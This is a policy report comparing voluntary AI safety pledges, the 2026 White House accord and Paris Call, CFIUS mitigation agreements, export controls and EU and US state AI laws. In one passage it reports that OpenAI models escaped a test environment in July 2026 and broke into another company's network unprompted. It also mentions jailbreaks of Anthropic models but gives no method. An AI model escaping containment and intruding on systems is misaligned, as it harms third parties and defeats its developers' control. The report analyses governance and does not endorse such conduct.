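At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise, and four others joined later. Each would publish a safety framework that defined intolerable levels of risk, and would not develop or release a model whose risk it could not keep below those levels. G42, the Abu Dhabi company that invested in Cerebras, was among the signers. By the end of 2025, at least 12 companies had published a framework.

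The best-known voluntary commitments are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They work in broadly similar ways. The company tests whether a model can do specific dangerous things, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, and adopts stronger safeguards if the model crosses a threshold. The company also sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and interprets the results.

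On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an accord with four main points in fewer than 400 words. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and have a board committee review the audit reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", while xAI's Elon Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework" (AFP, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, 2026).

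Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The audits themselves have no deadline. The companies will write the standards, and the auditors will start work up to a month before those standards are due.

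Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive findings from those evaluations. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signers also promised shutdown mechanisms, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord.

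| Commitment | Testing | Security | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Internal and external tests | Protection of unreleased weights, including from insiders | Support for trust and safety teams |
| Seoul, 2024 | Risk assessments against published thresholds | Protection of unreleased weights, including from insiders | Assigned roles and resources |
| Company frameworks | Tests for named dangerous capabilities | Stronger protection for more capable models | Internal approval of major decisions |
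| White House accord, 2026 | Monitoring of capabilities and behaviour; an external auditor | Controls to stop models from hacking other systems | Board committee that reviews audit reports |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Shared methods and independent evaluation | Compliance with national safety standards | Responsibility according to each company's role |

### Scoring the 2023 pledges

Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept the 2023 pledges. They broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

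The average company met 16 of the 30 indicators, or 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77, while Apple scored 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of major developers, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. The overall average is therefore low partly because it includes companies such as Salesforce and Adobe, which are not known for training the most dangerous models.

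Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the safety obligation that CFIUS could most easily justify. Eleven companies scored zero. The study's abstract gives the average as about 17 percent. Its results section gives 22.9 percent, but the individual company scores fit the lower figure. Anthropic was the only company with public evidence of an insider threat programme. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the American testing institute.

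A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because most of the pledges did not require companies to publish evidence, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. Meta, which scored zero on weight security, was also publishing the weights of its main models at the time, so it had less to protect. But without disclosure, the public cannot tell whether a company has a security programme at all.

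High scores are also uncertain, because the researchers relied on what the companies wrote about themselves. They gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they had no products that generate either. The study could not show whether the pledges had changed what companies did, since some would probably have tested their models anyway.

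Later scorecards cover more than the 2023 pledges. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked independent experts to grade eight developers in December 2025, and none scored above C+ overall. The institute chose its own criteria, so a low grade could reflect a practice that a company never promised to adopt. It is too early to score the September 2026 accord because its first deadlines fall at the end of December.

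### Promises kept, missed and rewritten

Anthropic showed in April 2026 that a company can hold back a valuable product without a legal order. It judged its Mythos model too dangerous for public release and gave it only to the government and a few dozen security vendors and technology companies, according to HSF Kramer. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. Reports soon followed that users could bypass them.

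In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a safety commitment about a week before keeping it. Its policy required stronger protections for any model that might significantly help people make biological weapons. The company could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so it released the model with those protections. But it had already relaxed the security standard, so the model's weights no longer had to be safe from theft by employees with access to the systems that processed them. The change was significant because an investor's government might try to recruit such an employee.

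Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a safety report, although it had promised in 2023 to publish one for each significant new model. It said the release was experimental, and published a short report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was fulfilling them. The two sides could disagree because the commitments did not define a release clearly enough. The draft terms for the $2 billion deal would prevent such a dispute by counting from the first use by anyone outside the company.

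Some companies have rewritten promises that became inconvenient. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the decision publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate, and instead promised regular public risk reports and a safety roadmap. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that it made little sense for one company to make the earlier promise alone while competitors moved ahead quickly.

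Kaplan's argument also applies to binding conditions. A mitigation agreement would bind one developer but not its competitors, so that developer would soon ask for looser terms. However, the government would have to agree to any change, whereas Anthropic could change its policy by itself.

A company can also ignore warnings without clearly breaking a promise. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network without being told to. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. The 2023 pledge to test models did not specify how to contain them during tests. A mitigation agreement that gives testers models without safeguards would need a containment rule, or it could increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

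### The two approaches side by side

| | Voluntary commitments | Mitigation agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any company that agrees to sign | Only parties to a deal that CFIUS can review |
| Content | Testing, security, reporting and governance; sometimes a promise not to release a model | Mostly limits on access to technology and data; terms must address a risk from the deal |
| Precision | Usually broad aims, with details left to the company | Can name systems, people and deadlines, though some older agreements were vague |
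| Verification | Company reports, outside researchers, testers the company invites | Government inspections, and auditors or monitors that officials approve |
| Publicity | The promise is public, but evidence of compliance often is not | Usually secret, including most offenders' names |
| Sanction | Bad publicity; possibly a lawsuit if the promise misled customers or investors | Fines, court orders or a reopened review |
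| Ease of change | The company can rewrite its own policy | The government must agree |

Companies can more safely make broad promises when nobody can enforce them. In Seoul, developers said they would abandon a model whose risks they could not control. Their lawyers would be very unlikely to let them sign the same commitment in a mitigation agreement, where a disagreement about the risk could lead to a fine of billions of dollars. A negotiator who tried to make such a promise binding would probably get a narrower one.

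Binding terms do not guarantee compliance either. The agencies made only 40 site visits in 2025, and the Treasury has published just nine fines in the history of CFIUS. CFIUS publishes no compliance rate for its mitigation agreements, so nobody outside government can say whether companies do better on them than the 53 percent average for the White House pledges.

An industry body could make voluntary commitments firmer. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA can fine or expel American brokers, and these threats are effective because the law generally requires brokers who deal with the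 public to be members. Without a similar legal requirement, an AI developer could simply leave the standards body.

Competition law is another obstacle, since companies that jointly agreed to delay their products might face an antitrust suit. LawAI points to a possible solution in the Defense Production Act, which also contains CFIUS's powers. The Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies acting under one have a defence against antitrust claims. Such an agreement could cover shared safety standards or even the pace of training, and would not require a foreign investor.

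### The cost of secrecy

Public scrutiny is the weakest point of mitigation agreements. Wang and three colleagues could score 16 companies because the White House had published the pledges. They could not have done the same for the 234 agreements that CFIUS monitors, because outsiders do not know the terms of most of them, or even which companies signed.

Public documents also make it easier to notice when a company weakens a promise. Researchers noticed Anthropic's change to its insider standard because they could compare the old policy with the new one. If a developer and its monitoring agency relaxed a similar term through confidential letters, the change might stay secret for years. Rivals, customers and the developer's own employees would have no published terms to hold the company to.

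Losing scrutiny by employees is especially harmful, because they are often the first to learn of a broken promise. Engineers who have read the company's public policy can recognise and report a breach of it, but they may not know that a shortcut is illegal if they have never seen the mitigation agreement.

The secrecy has some benefits. A company may tell officials about a weakness that it would never admit in public, and publishing a list of the servers that hold its model weights would help hackers. But most safety terms could be public without helping hackers. The company could publish the number of days that testers get with each model, the auditor's name and the date of the last audit, while keeping the list of servers confidential.

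The agreement could require the developer to publish these terms itself and to give notice within 30 days of any change. This would combine public scrutiny with the government's power to inspect and punish.

### The June 2026 order on access before release

The United States can also influence developers when no foreign investment is involved, for example through Executive Order 14409. This June 2026 order concerns giving the government up to 30 days with a new model before release. According to HSF Kramer, it expressly creates no licence or permit requirement.

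Google, OpenAI and Anthropic saw a draft of the framework for these reviews and suggested changes in late July, according to a Politico report cited in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). Because the framework is unpublished, the public cannot check what participating developers have agreed to, which removes the main advantage of a voluntary commitment.

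The framework covers more developers than CFIUS can because it applies whether or not a company has foreign investors. It also applies at a useful time, just before release. But a developer can decline to take part, and a future president could revoke the order, as Trump revoked President Biden's. A mitigation agreement would continue under a new president unless officials agreed to change or end it.

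HSF Kramer doubts that participation is really voluntary, because the government can threaten a developer with export controls. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, though no public order required it to.

### The Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 restricting foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. According to a letter from five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), the company shut down both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality.

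The Commerce Department did not disclose its security concern at first. It later described the problem as a narrow jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The department and Anthropic then negotiated in private for eighteen days. On 26 June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for some trusted partners, and four days later the department lifted the controls completely.

CFIUS could not have acted this way. Its review can take 105 days, and it would have needed a foreign investor with some connection to the jailbreak, while Commerce needed only a risk from foreign access. In practice, Commerce obtained a worldwide halt to a public model, which is the kind of safety measure CFIUS would find hardest to justify.

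The directive was also much blunter than a mitigation agreement. It did not set out in advance what tests Anthropic had to pass or how the company could appeal. The senators asked officials to explain their standards and to say whether they had used the threat of export controls to get changes to models. They also warned that sudden shutdowns would push customers towards Chinese models. One advantage of negotiated terms is that a developer knows its duties beforehand and can plan for them.

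Anthropic's earlier cooperation did not protect it. HSF Kramer reports that the company had given officials a preview of the model and worked with them to reduce the risks. Under CFIUS, a company has a clearer reason to agree to conditions because it gets a safe harbour for its deal, but that would not stop Commerce from restricting the developer's models the following week.

Courts have not settled how far Commerce can go. Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of suing, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, challenged the directive. LawAI notes that export controls also generally do not cover software that a company has published for anyone to use. This is a major gap because a developer could escape the controls by releasing its weights openly, which could be the worst outcome for safety.

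### AI statutes in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act is the strongest alternative. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's testing and security duties against any developer that offers the most capable general-purpose models in the EU. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order the developer to withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

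California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so the law makes part of a formerly voluntary promise enforceable. But the company still writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

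New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires a developer to let government testers examine its models before release. The fines are small for a frontier developer, although a public lawsuit by a state attorney general could do more damage.

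The state laws may not last, as Congress has tried to override state AI rules. The five senators want a statute that sets clear rules for reviewing frontier models, but Duball reports that President Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has called agreement in Congress "elusive". The White House accord leaves open the possibility of turning its four steps into law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves important questions unanswered.

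Victims of an AI incident can also sue for damages. OpenAI faces a class action under California's computer fraud law over the July 2026 break-in. A large award could deter carelessness at every developer, including those without foreign investors, but it would come only after the harm had occurred and the claimants had proved their case.

### What investment review can add

Investment review adds most where the danger comes from the investor. The other measures do little when a foreign fund's board observer sees a slide on a new training method. A mitigation agreement can put a security officer in the boardroom and require an auditor to compare two sets of board papers. Export controls do neither, though they may forbid the transfer of some technical information.

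A mitigation agreement can also give the American government a lasting right to inspect a particular developer. The June order gives officials a brief look at a model if the company agrees, and the state laws rely mostly on what companies publish or report. Under a mitigation agreement, officials could search for stray copies of the weights at any time, and a developer that refused could face a fine or court order. Only the EU has comparable powers over the largest developers, and it doesn't have to share its findings with the United States.

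Investment review adds much less for general testing before release. The EU can demand such tests from every major developer in its market, while CFIUS would need a suitable deal and a convincing link to the investor. American testers already examine many models with the developers' consent, so a binding condition would mainly matter if a developer withdrew that consent, as Anthropic did in Britain.

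An investment agreement could also make some existing promises enforceable. For example, Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor under the White House accord. If a foreign fund later wanted a board seat at the company, CFIUS could ask for the same auditor to check the security of its model weights every quarter, against a standard that officials had approved. Anthropic could hardly argue that an outside audit was impractical. CFIUS generally cannot make a company promise to obey existing law, but it could still use a voluntary commitment because that is not law.

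If developers expected officials to turn their public pledges into binding conditions, they might make future pledges vaguer. CFIUS could reduce this risk by borrowing only pledges that directly address the investor's access, such as those on weight security and insider threats. Wang and colleagues found the least public evidence of compliance on weight security, so an enforceable duty could make the most difference there.
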